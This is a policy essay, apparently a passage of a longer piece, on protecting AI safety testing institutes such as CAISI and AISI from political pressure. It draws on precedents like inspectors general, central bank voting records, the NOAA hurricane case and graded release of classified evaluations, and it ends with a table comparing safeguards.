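A rule that requires written reasons for a dismissal is hard to enforce. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside a government department. Since 2022 the notice has also had to include detailed reasons specific to the case. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general without notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the removals were illegal, but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. Congress learned of the dismissals but, even after the ruling, got no proper explanation for them.

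Recording dissent is less of a burden on a government and has worked better in practice. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee votes. New Zealand followed in April 2026, when the finance minister, Nicola Willis, made individual votes public and required meeting records to identify who held which view when members materially disagreed, according to investingLive's *NZ makes RBNZ votes public* (2026).

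Scientific bodies sometimes publish their internal disagreements. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, its published files showed that its statisticians had objected. The disclosure did not reverse the approval, but it helped outsiders judge the drug, and Medicare later restricted payment for it.

Voting works better for a committee that sets one interest rate than for a team that reports dozens of measurements. Testers could instead record disagreements about what the measurements mean, such as how dangerous a given success rate is. Publishing names might expose junior staff to harassment or hurt their chances of a job at an AI company, so an institute could publish the objection without the name, which it would keep on file. An official who wanted a softer conclusion with no published objection would then have to persuade every tester.

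American agencies also have scientific integrity policies, which forbid officials to suppress or alter findings. The best-known test came in September 2019, when Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama and local forecasters corrected him. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, issued an unsigned statement disavowing their correction. An outside panel found in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director had violated the agency's policy. The policy helped establish what happened but led to no serious penalty. In 2025 Trump nominated Jacobs to run NOAA, and the Senate confirmed him.

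Staff may also keep quiet. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that some CDC and Food and Drug Administration staff had not reported what they thought was political interference during the pandemic, some because they feared retaliation and others because they did not know how. A president who does not want to be bound by an integrity policy can also rewrite it. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to withdraw the integrity policies they had adopted under President Biden, and put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations of the new standards.

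### Keeping some things secret

These rules should not force an institute to publish everything, since some details would help attackers. Test scores are less sensitive than test methods, because attackers can run their own tests once a model is on sale.

Companies have legitimate secrets too, and one that found its training methods in a public report would probably stop sharing its models. The June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Gizmodo. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* quotes the terms, which include confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on disclosure.

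The claim of secrecy is still easy to abuse, because outsiders cannot check it. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials to classify anything to prevent embarrassment, but officials who classify too much rarely suffer for it. Graded release limits the abuse by dividing each evaluation into layers:

1. **A public summary** gives the main results, the conditions that readers need in order to interpret them, and the kind of material left out.
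2. **A classified annex** holds the successful attacks, the weaknesses in safeguards and any secrets that belong to the company.
3. **An outside reader**, such as a legislative committee or an inspector, sees both and can say publicly whether the summary is fair.

For the April test of Mythos, the summary could have contained everything AISI published, including its warning that the simulated network had no active defenders. The annex would have held the commands the model used. If AISI had left out that warning, the outside reader could have objected without revealing any of the commands.

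Secrecy should also have an end date. Google's security team, Project Zero, usually gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. An institute could do the same for flaws that a developer can fix. A deadline does not work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded, so some attack methods would have to stay in the annex indefinitely. New Zealand's 2021 Act has a sensible rule for a similar problem. A minister may delay publishing an instruction to trade currency if publication would stop the trades from working, but must reconsider the delay at least once a year and publish once the reason for it has gone.

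Britain already has a suitable kind of reader in the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose MPs and peers can see classified material. Its public reports mark most deletions with asterisks. But the prime minister reviews them first, so the government can delay them. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference, and he did not clear it before the December election. The report came out in July 2020. The committee has also complained that its staff depend on the Cabinet Office. That would be awkward if the committee oversaw AISI, which is now part of the same department.

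The Commerce Department's inspector general would be the natural reader inside the US government. In July 2020 she complained that the department was holding up her report on the hurricane affair by claiming privilege over parts of it without saying which. A rule on graded release should therefore make officials justify each deletion separately and by a deadline. If they miss the deadline, the summary should be released.

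### Replaying the June 2026 order

An override clause would have applied directly to the instruction that CAISI pause its public reports. Suppose that Congress had already passed one with four parts:

- Nobody in government may stop, delay or change the institute's reports except through a written order from the commerce secretary.
- The order must give its scope and reasons, and it lapses after 90 days unless the secretary signs a new one.
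- The secretary must publish the order at once. Under a security exception, the reasons may stay secret, but the public must still learn that the order exists, which reports it covers and when it ends. Congress's intelligence committees and the department's inspector general receive the full text within a week.
- The director must tell the same readers about any instruction that arrives by another route.

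Events might then have gone like this:

1. **2 June.** Trump signs the executive order. It gives three agencies 60 days to build the classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The clause does not affect this, and CAISI carries on publishing.
2. **The following days.** Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, tells CAISI to pause its reports. His instruction has no legal force, so Chris Fall, CAISI's director, asks for an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross to help manage the institute, so he probably signs.
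3. **9 June.** Lutnick uses the security exception. A public notice announces that reports on the cyber abilities of American models will stop until 7 September, for reasons of national security. In reality, the public learned of the pause that day from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal.
4. **By 16 June.** The committees and the inspector general read the reasons. If Lutnick argues that detailed scores help attackers, they can ask why a summary would not be safe. If he simply wants no rival to the new classified process, they can say that this is not a security reason.
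5. **26 June.** Senator Ted Budd writes his letter. The real one relied on the Journal's story for the fact that an order existed, as the first footnote in Budd shows. Now he can challenge the scope of a published order, and the White House cannot decline to confirm it.
6. **July.** CAISI publishes its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Readers know from the notice whether the order ever covered Chinese models, which they could not tell in reality.
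7. **7 September.** The order lapses. The deadline for the classified process passed five weeks earlier, so Lutnick can no longer easily justify the pause as a temporary measure while officials set it up. He must sign again or let CAISI resume.

The clause might not have produced any extra reports, because Lutnick could have renewed the order every 90 days for as long as he was willing to defend it. It also would not have changed the restrictions on Mythos and Fable, which officials seem to have decided on without CAISI. The White House could still have kept its own testing framework unpublished, and Lutnick could still have replaced Fall.

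The second step is the weakest. If Fall had quietly agreed to hold the reports back, nobody would have needed to give an order, and the clause would have exposed nothing. A publication deadline helps because CAISI would have had to explain a missing report no matter who caused the delay. Protection from dismissal would also help, since a director is more likely to insist on a written order from someone who cannot fire them.

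Enforcement would also have depended on Congress, because a lawsuit would have been unlikely to succeed. An outside researcher would struggle to persuade an American court that going without a report was a concrete injury. Republicans controlled both houses in June 2026 and had little incentive to embarrass their own president, though Budd's letter suggests at least one of them would have asked about the order.

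### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Pressure it answers | Precedent | Cost | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override clause | Secret orders to stop or change reports | Canada, New Zealand and Britain, for central banks | Slower action in a real emergency | Persuade the director to hold back "voluntarily" |
| Right to publish | Refusal of permission to publish | Britain's Food Standards Agency | Mistakes and harmful details can get out | Take the subject away from the institute |
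| Publication deadline | Delay until the news matters less | British official statistics | Rushed or narrower tests | Starve the institute of staff, or have it publish an empty summary |
| Limits on early sight | Late edits and prepared spin | Office for National Statistics, since 2017 | Ministers face questions unprepared | Get informal briefings while tests are running |
| Public correction of misquotation | Selective quotation | UK Statistics Authority | Draws the institute into political arguments | Repeat the claim anyway |
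| Freedom for advisers to speak | Punishment for public disagreement | British principles of 2010 | Ministers may confide less in advisers | Vet candidates before appointing them |
| Written reasons for dismissal | Removal after an unwelcome finding | American inspectors general | Public airing of personal failings | Ignore the rule, or press the director to resign |
| Recorded dissent | Pressure to agree on a softer conclusion | Central bank committees; the Aduhelm files | Staff may become targets | Hire people who agree |
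| Integrity policy with outside investigators | Altered or suppressed findings | The NOAA hurricane case | Slow, and it needs staff to come forward | Rewrite the policy, or promote the offender |
| Graded release | Secrecy used to hide embarrassment | Intelligence and Security Committee | The annex may leak | Delay clearance of the summary |
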